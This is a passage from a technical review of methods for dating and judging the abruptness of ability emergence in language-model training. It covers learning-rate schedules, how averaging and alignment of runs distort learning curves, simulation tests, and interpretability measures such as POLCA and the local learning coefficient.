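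Other training choices can also make models with similar losses differ in ability or memorisation. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differed only in weight decay and finds that some had similar pretraining losses but performed differently after further training. In *TRAP* (2026), models trained with higher learning rates gave more probability to private details from their training data than models trained with lower rates, even when both fitted the training set equally well.

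Plotting an ability against loss can also make a sudden change look gradual. If a new ability lowers the loss by 0.1 within 50 steps, the improvement looks like a jump when plotted against steps but spreads over 0.1 units when plotted against loss. If an ability improves gradually while the loss is flat, the improvement looks sudden when plotted against loss. Loss can even rise, as it did on new data late in the training of Daniels's larger models because of overfitting. Researchers should at least measure loss on the same held-out text throughout, since a new training mixture can change the training loss without any change in the model.

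### Comparing runs with different schedules

The best comparison is to train both models under the same schedule, with several seeds each, and then repeat this under a second schedule. A single schedule may suit one model better, as the original cosine schedule did in Aquino-Michaels's experiment. The results should include Kaplan–Meier curves, with collapsed runs counted separately.

When retraining is too expensive, researchers can convert the onset intervals from steps to another measure of training progress, such as summed learning rate. Suppose one model has a constant learning rate of 0.001 and acquires an ability between steps 3,800 and 4,200, while another has a cosine schedule over 10,000 steps with the same peak and acquires it between steps 4,600 and 5,000. The intervals don't overlap in steps, but in summed learning rate they are 3.80–4.20 and 3.88–4.09, so the schedules could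 account for the whole difference. This doesn't prove that the schedules caused it, since summed learning rate may be the wrong measure for that ability. But the difference in steps is no longer good evidence that one model learns faster.

Changing the schedule partway through a run is a more direct test. If a run never acquired the ability, the trainer can return to a checkpoint from before the learning rate fell much and train two copies, one at the higher rate and one on the original schedule. If only the first copy learns the task, and this happens repeatedly with different data orders, the falling rate was preventing the run from learning it. To test whether a high rate delays the ability, the trainer can lower the rate earlier, or start decay branches from several points in the run, and see whether the ability appears earlier too.

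Others can convert a date only if the report gives the peak and final learning rates, the length and shape of the warmup and decline, and the planned number of steps in the schedule. The planned length matters even if the run stopped early. At step 2,000, training under Aquino-Michaels's two cosine schedules had used the same amount of data, but one learning rate had reached zero and the other was still at half its peak. The report should also give the optimiser, its weight decay, the batch size, and the steps at which the trainer restarted the run or changed any setting or the data. A published log of the learning rate at every step, preferably with the sizes of the weight matrices, would let readers calculate most of these clocks themselves.

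## Avoid averages that hide stages or invent them

A published learning curve is nearly always an average over test questions, and often also over runs with different seeds or over neighbouring checkpoints. Any of these averages can change the shape of the curve, even if the researcher chose the metric, checkpoints and clock well.

### A thousand jumps can make a straight line

Suppose a model learns a thousand skills, each within 100 steps, at dates spread evenly over 100,000 steps. On a test that covers all the skills equally, the average score rises in a straight line, by 0.1 percentage points every 100 steps. Its transition width is 80,000 steps, while the width for each skill is 80. Testing more checkpoints would hardly help, because only one skill improves at a time and learning it adds only 0.1 points to the average.

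The average can also be smooth when some skills are much more common than others. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) covers the case where the *k*-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to *k*^(−(*α*+1)) and the model learns the most common skills first. Once it has learned *k* skills, the remaining loss is proportional to *k*^(−*α*). If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the model reaches skill *k* at a time proportional to *k*^(*α*+1), which gives

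remaining loss ∝ *t*^(−*α*/(*α*+1)).

With *α* = 1, four times as much training halves the loss. The first skill accounts for 61% of the initial loss, so its jump is obvious, but learning the hundredth removes only about 1% of the loss remaining by then. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar result for a two-layer network that learns to imitate another. The network learns to match each of the other's neurons abruptly, but its total loss follows a smooth power law.

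An average over skills can also contain a plateau that no single skill has. If the model learns half of the thousand skills between steps 10,000 and 20,000 and the other half between steps 80,000 and 90,000, the average stays at 50% for 60,000 steps. Someone might conclude that the model had half-learned everything and was reorganising itself. Psychologists have explained plateaus in human learning this way since an 1899 study of telegraph operators. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) accepts that explanation for some complex activities, but points out that averaging different curves over learners or skills can also produce a plateau.

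Breaking results down by question type helps if the researcher already knows which questions belong together. Otherwise, they have to group the questions by their learning curves.

### Clustering the loss curves of single examples

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such groups in a 9-million-weight transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. They recorded the loss on each of 5,000 answer digits throughout training and clustered digits whose loss curves had similar shapes. The clusters largely matched the digits' positions (thousands, hundreds, tens or units), because the model learned the positions at different times.

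This method didn't find carrying, the skill of adding 1 when the column to the right sums to ten or more. In the cluster with the most carries, only 51% of the digits needed one. That is close to chance, since adding random numbers produces a carry in 45% of tens digits and about 50% of hundreds digits. A digit with a carry requires several skills, and its loss curve combines their effects.

To separate these effects, the researchers developed POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation), which divides each change in loss among directions in weight space. A direction is a fixed proportion in which all the weights move together. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, the part of an example's loss change that belongs to direction *b* is approximately

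(slope of the example's loss along *b*) × (distance the weights moved along *b*) + a correction for curvature.

Adding up these parts from the start of training gives the example's projected loss along *b*. The researchers chose 50 directions, one every 200 steps, each time taking the one along which the loss curved most sharply after excluding those already chosen. They clustered the projected loss curves separately for each direction, so a digit could belong to one group for its position and another for carrying.

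The table compares the results for different choices of curve and direction. The last column gives the share of clusters whose sharpest bend came after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

| Curves used for clustering | Carries in the purest cluster | Clusters with a late bend |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Projected loss, random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| Projected loss, directions from checkpoints in shuffled order | 85.6% | 30.4% |
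| Projected loss, POLCA's directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

Even random directions separated carries from other digits quite well, which is good evidence that the model handles carrying distinctly. The evidence that parts of the learning happened late and abruptly is weaker, because random directions showed almost no late bends.

The researchers also applied POLCA to a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. They kept 26 of 30 directions, and 22 of these had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and the loss for similar-looking phrases, such as list items, moved in opposite directions. Clusters based on ordinary loss showed jumps only very early in training.

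### When a cluster is spurious

A cluster may be spurious, with members that share nothing the model learned. For the Wikipedia clusters, the researchers chose the descriptions after seeing the clusters, and a cluster qualified if one or two parts of speech covered 70% of its tokens at a given position. Some clusters will pass this test by chance because some parts of speech are common. Applying the same rule to random groups of tokens would show how often. The 97.3% for carries is probably somewhat too high as well, because it is the highest value over all 50 directions, and the researchers had chosen the clustering settings and type of direction that worked best on arithmetic.

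The jump may not be real even if the members belong together. Before clustering, the researchers removed every token whose projected loss rose along the direction, an average of 2,361 of the 5,000 digits and 6,656 of the 12,600 Wikipedia tokens. About half would also be removed if each token's loss drifted up or down at random. The remaining curves all fall because of this selection, so their fall isn't evidence of learning. The bends come from the greatest-acceleration rule described earlier, which gives a date even for a curve with no real jump. When applied to a falling loss, the formula as printed finds the end of the drop rather than its start.

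Finally, a sudden fall in loss along one direction may have no effect on the model's answers. If the loss on some tokens falls by 0.3 along one direction and rises by 0.3 along another, the model hasn't become better at predicting them. In the arithmetic model, the ordinary loss curves for digits with and without carries were hard to tell apart. A bend in the projected curve therefore shows when one component of learning changed, which may not be when the model became able to carry.

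A cluster is more convincing if its description, such as "tens digits that need a carry", can also be used to pick out new examples. Those new examples should show the same bend in projected loss without any filtering, and runs with other seeds should show a similar bend. To date the ability itself, researchers would also need to see ordinary loss or accuracy on those examples change at the same time.

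### What averaging over seeds does

If several runs each jump at a different time, their average rises gradually. Howe's 30 small transformers learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. If every run had jumped instantaneously and the jump times were roughly normally distributed, the average would still have had a transition width of about 1,100 steps. That width measures how much the seeds differ, not how fast any model learned.

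With few runs, the average can instead show stages that don't exist. Suppose ten runs jump from 0% to 100%, the first at step 10,000, the second at step 20,000 and so on, and each jump takes 1,000 steps. The average rises in ten jumps of 10 points, separated by plateaus of 9,000 steps, even though each run jumps only once. Adding ten more seeds would add jumps at other points in training, whereas real stages in the model's development would stay where they were.

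Plotting every run as a thin line avoids both errors. If there are too many runs for that, a histogram of their scores at each checkpoint shows whether a 50% average comes from runs that are all near 50% or from a mixture of successes and failures.

### Better runs or more successful runs

When runs divide into successes and failures, the average has three parts:

average score = *a* × *S* + (1 − *a*) × *F*,

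where *a* is the share of successful runs, *S* their average score and *F* the average score of the others. A rise from 20% to 80% could mean that every run improved from 20% to 80%, or that the number of perfect runs went from two in ten to eight in ten while the rest stayed at zero. A developer with a single run would see steady progress in the first case and a sudden jump at an unpredictable time in the second.

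Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of distribution when they trained small models to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. The three-layer models' scores clustered around 70% on sentences that required the correct grammatical rule. Most of the six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned a simpler, wrong rule.

In the addition experiments, the most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the average rose more gradually. The share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs also changed mostly gradually. Someone who trained one model per size would probably have seen a jump, because a single run's score is likely to be near the most common one. The median can jump too, because it switches from failure to success when the share of successful runs passes one half, even if that share climbs steadily.

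On a counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the models became wider. The fall came from a drop in the share of runs that succeeded, meaning those that scored above 50%. The average score of successful runs improved throughout, so it would be misleading to conclude from the overall average that wider models were worse at counting over part of the range.

These experiments varied model size and training data, but the same formula applies to successive checkpoints. For each checkpoint, researchers should report the share of successful runs (or a survival curve if some runs stopped early) and the scores within each group. The average among successful runs can fall even when no run gets worse, because slower runs join the group later. For example, if three runs score 95% and two more then cross the threshold with 30%, the average drops from 95% to 69%.

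### Group curves in psychology

Psychologists faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on animal learning, traces it to the 1930s, when Krechevsky argued for studying individual animals. In 1956, William Estes worked out which inferences a group curve supports. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* (Smith and Ell, 2015), he warned that infinitely many sets of individual curves could produce the same average.

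Estes also gave a rule, which the textbook chapter *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* explains: an average keeps the shape of the individual curves if each parameter either stands alone or multiplies something that depends only on time. In *a* + *bt* + *ct*², for example, averaging over learners averages *a*, *b* and *c*. In *a* + *b*e^(−*ct*), the parameter *c* is inside the exponential, so averaging changes the shape.

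The logistic curves used earlier fail this test because their midpoint and scale are inside the exponential. If every run has a scale of 10 billion tokens, each transition is 44 billion tokens wide. If the midpoints also vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20 billion, the average curve's transition is about 68 billion tokens wide. Fitting an S-curve to the average curve therefore gives the wrong width for the individual runs, even if the fit looks good. Researchers should fit each run separately and then average the fitted midpoints and widths.

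Averaging may explain why psychologists held for years that performance improves with practice as a power law. The textbook chapter reports that Heathcote and colleagues examined individual learners in 2000, found that exponential curves fitted better, and attributed the earlier conclusion to averaged data. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) supports this explanation mathematically, describing how averaging exponential functions tends to give a power function.

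Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004), in *The Learning Curve*, made the best-known case that individual learning is often abrupt. They examined each animal's records from several standard experiments: pigeons pecking a lit key for food, rabbits and rats learning to blink at a signal, rats checking a food hopper or running a maze, and mice finding a hidden platform in water. The group curves rose smoothly and levelled off, but individual animals typically went from untrained to trained performance in an abrupt, often step-like rise. They concluded that the group curve can't measure the rate of learning, and recommended finding when each animal began responding instead. Musfeld, Souza and Oberauer describe a similar contrast between group and individual curves in human learning.

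Later work on rats complicates this conclusion. Harris, at the University of Sydney, fitted curves to individual rats learning to approach a food magazine. Their responses often began late but increased relatively gradually. The type of curve that Gallistel and colleagues had suggested fitted the data no better than a model in which learning grows smoothly but becomes visible only above a response threshold. Judging whether learning is abrupt still requires individual curves, but these may turn out to be gradual, and a threshold can still distort them.

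### Aligning runs can create a jump

When runs jump at different times, the usual remedy is to align them at their onsets before averaging. Psychologists call the result a backward learning curve. Smith and Ell simulated 50 learners who each jumped from about 50% accuracy to nearly 100%, but at different times. The ordinary average rose gradually, while the aligned average showed the jump.

However, aligning runs on their first crossing of a threshold can also produce a jump from noise. Suppose many runs are guessing on 100 four-choice questions, and a researcher aligns them at the first checkpoint where each scores 30% or more. The average at that checkpoint is about 32%, because only lucky scores qualify. The average one checkpoint earlier is about 24%, because any score of 30% or more would have become the alignment point. The aligned curve rises by 8 points between the two checkpoints,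 although no run has learned anything.

The same selection makes first crossings too early, and here it also distorts the curve's shape. In this example, the average drops back to 25% at the next checkpoint, which should make the researcher suspicious. But if the rule requires three successive crossings, the average is about 32% at all three checkpoints, and the false rise looks more like lasting progress.

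Smith and Ell checked how much this bias mattered in experiments where people had to discover a rule for sorting images. They scored participants in blocks of six trials and aligned them at the start of a sustained run of blocks with at least five of six correct. In one experiment, average accuracy was 56% before that point and 97% after it. A person with a true accuracy of 56% gets five or six right in about 18% of blocks. The last block before the alignment point can't have a score that high, so its expected score falls to about 50%.

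Smith and Ell simulated 676 combinations of true accuracy to estimate the effect on the full periods before and after alignment. At accuracy levels like the participants', the measured change almost exactly matched the true change, so the jump of about 41 points was real. A bias of a few points would matter much more for a claimed jump of 10 points.

With language models, researchers can avoid the bias by splitting the test questions at random. They use one half to find each run's alignment point and plot the scores from the other half. In the guessing example, the plotted scores average 25% before, at and after the alignment point. If the runs really jump, the plotted scores jump too. Researchers can then swap the halves and average the two results to use all the questions.

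This works only if the halves are independent. Balancing correct answers across option positions keeps a bias towards one option from raising the scores on both halves. A real jump can look slightly too gradual in the second half, because noise in the first half puts some alignment points a checkpoint or more away from the true onset. Runs that never cross the threshold have no alignment point, so the plot should include a count of them.

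### Smoothing over time

Researchers often smooth a noisy curve by averaging neighbouring checkpoints, which can make a single run's jump look gradual. Suppose a model is tested every 1,000 steps and its score jumps from 0% to 100% between two checkpoints. A moving average over 11 checkpoints, centred on the current one, turns the jump into a ramp with a transition width of about 9,000 steps. The ramp begins five checkpoints before the first high score, so its start can look like an early warning of the new ability.

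Exponential smoothing uses only past scores. A common version is

new smoothed score = 0.9 × old smoothed score + 0.1 × current score.

This smoothing delays the onset without starting the rise early. At the first checkpoint after the jump, the smoothed score is 10%. It passes 50% six checkpoints later and 90% after another fifteen. A jump that happened within 1,000 steps now appears to take about 21,000.

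Smoothing is especially misleading across a known break in training. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* shows this in 20 subjects who learned over several sessions. When the moving window ran across the breaks between sessions, the average curve was smooth and S-shaped, which hid the discontinuities at the breaks. The equivalent breaks in a language model's training run are changes of data, restarts and sudden changes in the learning rate. A smoothing window should stop at each break and begin again after it.

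Using more test questions at each checkpoint reduces noise without mixing scores from different times. Researchers can still draw a smoothed line over the raw scores for readability, but they should calculate the onset and transition width from the raw scores.

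## Test whether an abrupt change is real

Even in a single run scored with a good metric, a smooth rise can look abrupt if the checkpoints are far apart and the test is small. A simulation can estimate how often a smooth rise would produce a jump as large as the observed one. If it often would, the jump is weak evidence of an abrupt change.

### Simulate a smooth rise

The researcher chooses a smooth curve for the underlying competence and puts it through the study's own procedure. The simulation computes the competence at each tested checkpoint, converts it with the study's metric (for exact match, by multiplying the token probabilities), and draws as many right and wrong answers as the real test had questions. It then applies any threshold or smoothing that the study used and records the largest rise between neighbouring checkpoints. The researcher repeats this thousands of times, shifting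 the curve at random along the training axis, because nobody knows where the real rise fell between the checkpoints. If *k* of *N* simulated runs contain a jump at least as large as the observed one, then

*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*N* + 1)

estimates the chance that this kind of smooth rise would look at least as abrupt.

Suppose a study tests a model every 20 billion tokens, and accuracy goes from 16% at one checkpoint to 72% at the next. The table gives the chance of a jump of at least 56 points if true accuracy rises from 0% to 100% along a logistic curve.

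| True transition width (billion tokens) | Chance with 50 questions | Chance with 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 84% | 83% |
| 44 | 10% | 0.6% |
| 88 | 0.1% | Almost zero |

With 50 questions, a rise 44 billion tokens wide would produce such a jump one time in ten, so the study can't rule it out, but a study with 200 questions can. A rise 22 billion tokens wide would usually produce the jump in either study, and adding questions wouldn't change that, because the checkpoints are nearly as far apart as the rise is wide. The larger study therefore supports a width below about 44 billion tokens, but not a sudden change. Researchers should run the simulation for a range of widths and report the widest one that remains plausible.

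The table assumes that chance affects each checkpoint's score independently. If the study uses the same questions at every checkpoint, and each answer switches permanently from wrong to right, the differences between checkpoints are less noisy, and the 10% in the table falls to about 6%. The simulation should therefore match the real test in this respect too, for example by giving each simulated question its own point at which the answer becomes right.

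The simulation should also copy how the researcher found the jump. If each smooth task has a 0.6% chance of looking this abrupt, someone who looks through 40 independent smooth tasks has a 21% chance of finding at least one that does. If the jump came during a cooldown, the simulated smooth curve should include the gain a cooldown can produce, as measured on a decay branch. The simulation can't help if a study reports only whether each checkpoint passed, because every rise then goes straight from fail to pass.

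### Compare fitted curves

Fitting several curves to the scores can show which descriptions the data allow. Three common candidates are

logistic: score = *b* + *a* / (1 + e^(−(*t* − *m*)/*s*)),

power law: score = *c* − *kt*^(−*α*),

broken line: a flat stretch, a straight rise and another flat stretch.

A power law with positive *k* and *α* rises fastest at the start and then slows, so it has no separate onset. A broken line has a definite start but no jump. A logistic curve can be gradual or abrupt, depending on *s*. If a logistic curve fits better than a power law, that is evidence of a delayed rise, but the rise could still take half the training run.

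Curves with more adjustable numbers fit better by chance. A standard correction is the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2 × (number of adjustable values) − 2 ln *L*,

where *L* is the probability of the data under the best fit, and a lower AIC is better. A logistic curve with four adjustable values must raise ln *L* by more than 2 to beat a straight line, which has two. This calculation goes wrong if it treats correlated checkpoints as independent. A more robust comparison fits the curves to scores from half of the questions and tests them on the other half.

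The data often aren't enough to determine the shape of the curve. For example, the logistic curve in the table has a width of 44 billion tokens and a midpoint at 100 billion, and a straight ramp from 72 to 128 billion tokens stays within about 6 percentage points of it everywhere. With 200 questions, the standard error near 50% accuracy is 3.5 points, so a few checkpoints won't reliably distinguish the two curves. But their transition widths are nearly the same, at 44 and 45 billion tokens, so the width is a better basis for a claim about abruptness than which curve fits best.

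### Measures of sharpness

Miller and colleagues measure sharpness from the same fitted curve that they use to date a jump. They studied grokking and fitted the accuracies on training and unseen examples with

accuracy(*t*) = *a* × erf(*s*(*t* − *t**)) + *b*.

Here *t** is the midpoint, and a larger *s* means a steeper rise, the opposite of the logistic scale above. The transition width is about 1.81/*s*.

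Their absolute measure is the steepest slope of the accuracy on unseen examples, 2*as*/√π. If accuracy rises from 0% to 100% and *s* is 0.01 per epoch, the steepest slope is 0.56 percentage points per epoch and the width is 181 epochs. This measure depends on the height of the rise as well as its duration, so a score that gains only 10 points over the same 181 epochs is one tenth as sharp.

Relative sharpness is the *s* for unseen examples divided by the *s* for training examples. If these are 0.01 and 0.1, the relative sharpness is 0.1. The ratio allows comparisons between tasks that take very different amounts of training, but it also changes when only the training curve changes. If the learning rate falls during the run, the two accuracies may rise at different learning rates, which also affects the ratio.

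Miller and colleagues tested both measures in the linear model of Levi and colleagues and in a small network that learned to tell whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones. In both settings, the jumps became less sharp as the delay between the two accuracies grew relative to the time of the first jump, so a long delay isn't evidence of a sudden transition.

High sharpness doesn't show that the competence itself changed abruptly. In the linear model, for example, the jump comes only from the cutoff for a correct answer. The fit also needs checkpoints inside the rise. If there are none, *s* can be almost arbitrarily large and the curve will still fit, so the data give only a minimum sharpness.

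### Inserting later attention patterns into an earlier model

A continuous score combined with an experiment on the model's internals gives better evidence that an abrupt change is real. Baherwani and colleagues report both for the Pythia models described earlier. In the runs they plotted, the probability of the right token jumped between neighbouring checkpoints on four tasks: copying a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and naming the right person in a sentence about two people.

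The variation in onset steps across seeds helps to rule out changes in the learning-rate schedule as the cause of the jumps. All runs of a given size followed the same schedule, so a change in it would tend to produce jumps at the same step in every run.

To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the last checkpoint without the ability to the first one with it. They gave both checkpoints the same prompt and copied one head's attention pattern, which sets how much the head takes from each earlier token, from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. They left everything else unchanged, including how the head determines what information to take from those tokens. They repeated this for each head and selected the 16 whose patterns most increased the probability of the right answer. Inserting all 16 patterns together gave the earlier checkpoint most of the ability.

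The earlier model could therefore already use the information once it attended to the right positions. On the copying task, one selected head attended to the previous token and another to the token to copy. Inserting more of the selected patterns raised the probability further, so the improvement didn't depend on a single head.

This experiment is better evidence of the cause of the change than of its speed, because it compares two checkpoints that are usually 1,000 steps apart. If the attention patterns had improved steadily over those steps, inserting the later patterns would have worked just as well. In a separate experiment, Baherwani and colleagues trained new models with 160 million weights for 5,000 steps and tested them every ten steps. They did this to compare onset dates, but plotting the probability every ten steps could also narrow the measured width of the transition about a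 hundredfold.

Another weak point is that the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the answer they wanted to restore, so some heads may help with that prompt by accident. In the largest model, two different copying prompts shared an average of about 6 of their 16 heads, compared with 1.5 expected by chance. That supports a common mechanism, although in one run the prompts shared only 2. A stronger test would select heads using some prompts and insert their patterns on others, with the same number of random heads as a control. Putting the earlier patterns into the later model would also show whether that model depends on the new ones.

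The onset also differed between prompts for the same task, so the main analysis used single prompts. Performance on one prompt can jump even if the share of prompts the model can handle rises gradually.

Baherwani and colleagues found clearer evidence of abruptness in a small transformer trained on an artificial task. The model had to predict 16 bits, each of which depended on three bits of the input. Its total loss had long plateaus and sudden drops, and each drop came when the model learned which input bits determined one output bit. When the researchers pushed its attention towards the right bits from the start, the plateaus disappeared and the model learned smoothly and almost at once. Changing the proposed cause during training supports the explanation more directly than comparing two checkpoints does. It is uncertain how far the result carries over to ordinary text, because text has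 no single correct attention pattern.

### Gradual progress inside a network that groks

An internal measure can also show that a sudden improvement in behaviour had a gradual cause. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 (that is, to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113). The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon fitted these perfectly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low before rising to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

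The researchers worked out how the finished network did the addition. It represented each number as an angle on a circle and added the angles. For inputs *a* and *b*, it scored each possible answer *c* by a weighted sum of terms

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113).

Every term is largest when *c* is the right remainder. For wrong answers, the terms for different values of *k* tend to cancel. The main network relied on five values of *k*, which the researchers call key frequencies. Removing these frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

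Nanda and colleagues knew how the general mechanism worked, so they could measure its development. Restricted loss, calculated with only the key frequencies kept, measures how well the mechanism works by itself. Excluded loss, calculated with those frequencies removed, measures how well the network does without it. Both changed continuously before accuracy jumped. The researchers divided training into memorisation, formation of the general mechanism, and a cleanup in which weight decay removed the memorised solution. Accuracy jumped during the cleanup, after the network had learned the general mechanism.

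There are therefore at least two defensible dates for when the ability emerged. The network developed the general method gradually, but became able to apply it reliably to new examples much more suddenly. The later date is better for determining when the network could solve new problems, while the restricted loss is better for detecting an early sign of the ability.

However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. A network's weights must eventually approach their final values, so a measure built from those values may improve smoothly even before the mechanism does anything useful. Repeating the calculation with other frequencies, or with the key frequencies from a different seed, would show how much of the progress is specific to the mechanism. Restricted loss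 is better evidence than similarity to the final weights because it tests whether the partial mechanism gives correct answers.

### Stages in the local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient doesn't require researchers to understand the mechanism first. It measures how quickly the set of nearby good solutions shrinks as the standard for a good solution becomes stricter. Let *V*(*ε*) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum. For small *ε*, apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

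*V*(*ε*) ∝ *ε*^*λ*,

and *λ* is the coefficient.

With one weight and a loss of *w*², the values that keep the loss below *ε* lie between −√*ε* and √*ε*, so *λ* is ½. With a loss of *w*⁴, the width of the range is proportional to *ε*^¼, so *λ* is ¼. Dividing *ε* by 16 divides the range by 4 in the first case and by 2 in the second. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to *λ*. The coefficient therefore resembles a count of the weights that matter, with each ordinary weight counting as one half. Making the loss steeper without changing the exponent doesn't affect *λ*, so a loss of 100*w*² also gives ½.

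Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, the published version of the study described earlier, estimated *λ* by letting the weights wander from each checkpoint. Each step followed the gradient, added random noise and pulled the weights back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is

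*λ̂* = *nβ* × (average loss while wandering − loss at the checkpoint),

where *nβ* is a constant, set to 21.7 for the language model. If many changes to the weights are harmless, the loss rises little and the estimate is low. Strictly, the theory applies only at a minimum of the loss, and a model in training usually isn't at one. The researchers found stable estimates anyway, but nobody has a full explanation for why.

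The table gives their results for the two-layer language model. The last column lists the main change that they found in each stage.

| Stage (steps) | Change in loss | Change in *λ̂* | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Common pairs of tokens |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
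| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Heads that copy repeated sequences |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | None found |

The loss fell more slowly per step, on average, in each stage than in the one before, so a reader could easily see one long slowdown in the loss curve. The coefficient changed direction twice. It fell in the third stage, which suggests that the model became simpler in some way while its predictions improved. The coefficient also divided the training of a second model, on a regression task, into five stages, but the first two boundaries were clearly visible in that model's loss.

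The language model's learning rate was constant, so the learning-rate schedule doesn't explain its stages. The regression model's learning rate rose for the first 250,000 steps and then fell. That peak lies inside the model's fourth stage, which ran from step 126,000 to step 320,000, so it didn't create a stage boundary, but it could have affected how the coefficient changed within the stage.

Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time, and placed boundaries where the slope was zero or close to it. They acknowledge that the result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the smoothing, the choice between ordinary and logarithmic time, and how close to zero counts. The choice of time axis doesn't affect exact zeros, but it can determine whether a nearly flat stretch counts as a boundary. The slope against log time is the slope per step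 multiplied by the step number, so the same change per step gives a slope 20 times as large at step 20,000 as at step 1,000.

All five seeds of the language model showed the first four stages. In three of them the last stage split in two, but estimates late in training were noisy and the researchers drew no conclusion from them. The repeated pattern is good evidence that the early boundaries aren't accidents of one run. The match between boundaries and changes in behaviour is less certain, because the researchers looked for changes in many measures after finding the boundaries. Placing boundaries at random and counting how many changes they match would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

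The stages support an ordered sequence of developments, but they do not establish that the changes were sudden, and most were gradual. In a run of 50,000 steps, the second stage lasted 5,600 and the fourth 8,500. The heads that attend to the previous token developed over the third and fourth stages, which together took about a fifth of the run.

The coefficient may not give advance warning either. In *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, Billa (2026) trained small transformers on eight tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, at three levels of difficulty. The coefficient moved at the same time as behaviour in 23 of the 24 cases and after it in the other. This timing is only as precise as the checkpoint spacing, which was 100 steps at first, 500 after step 10,000 and 2,000 after step 50,000. On harder tasks, the effective number of dimensions in the model's internal representations, which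 takes less compute to measure, often changed before the ability appeared. But it didn't reliably predict which ability would come next, and the early signal didn't carry over consistently to Pythia.

### When several measures move together

Agreement between measures is convincing evidence of a real change only if the measures could have disagreed. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare one character at a time. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text. Around epochs 230–250, the average length of correct words rose sharply, the variety of incorrect words peaked, and several statistics of the word counts changed direction. They concluded that so many measures changing together ruled out an artifact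 of the metric.

But all these measures come from the same generated text, so a sudden change in the text would change them all at once, whatever its cause. Greedy decoding was the default, and it can turn a gradual change in probabilities into an abrupt change in output. So although each measure varies continuously, they depend on a cutoff more than they appear to.

Some are also linked by arithmetic. Hong and Hong divided the text into windows of 21 words and calculated the variance of the number of correct words per window, divided by its mean. They did the same for incorrect words. If every word counts as one or the other, the two numbers in each window add up to 21. Suppose each word is independently correct with probability *q*. Then

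variance / mean for correct words = 1 − *q*,

variance / mean for incorrect words = *q*.

As *q* rises from 10% to 80%, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The study treats this kind of swap as a sign of reorganisation, but it would happen no matter how slowly the model learned to spell. The calculation doesn't explain the brief reversals the study reports around the transition, so those need a separate test.

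The paper gives neither the learning-rate schedule nor the checkpoint spacing. Its curves are averages over five seeds, so a sharp turn in the average means that the individual runs turned at nearly the same time. That could be a regular feature of learning this text, but a change in a shared learning-rate schedule would look the same. Training again with a constant learning rate would help separate the two explanations.

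A better test of agreement would use measures from different data, such as the loss on held-out text and the behaviour of particular attention heads. If both measures changed together in each seed, but at different times across seeds, neither the schedule nor a shared sample of text could easily explain that pattern.

### A rule that counts gradual change as many jumps

Some methods find transitions because of how they define a transition. In *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, Jithendrakumar (2026) fine-tuned image classifiers for 50 epochs and measured their class separability every five epochs. Class separability is the share of the variation in a layer's activity that comes from differences between image categories. Jithendrakumar counted a transition whenever separability in any of four parts of the network had changed by more than 5%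 of its starting value since the previous measurement.

Suppose separability rises in a straight line from 0.20 to 0.32. It gains 0.012 between measurements, or 6% of its starting value, so the rule counts ten transitions. If it instead jumps to 0.32 in a single step and stays there, the rule counts one. Measuring the steady rise after every epoch would give no transitions, because each change would be only 1.2%. The count therefore depends heavily on the measurement interval and can be highest when the change is most gradual.

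With measurements every five epochs, a run can have at most nine or ten transitions. The two larger networks averaged between 7.2 and 8.7 transitions across the four datasets, so most intervals counted as transitions, as we would expect from continuing drift. Jithendrakumar acknowledges that the study didn't test other thresholds. A higher count correlated strongly with lower accuracy on two datasets, but after controlling for which network was used, no significant correlation remained on any of the four. Even if the count did predict accuracy, it wouldn't be evidence of abrupt changes.

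### Emergent misalignment

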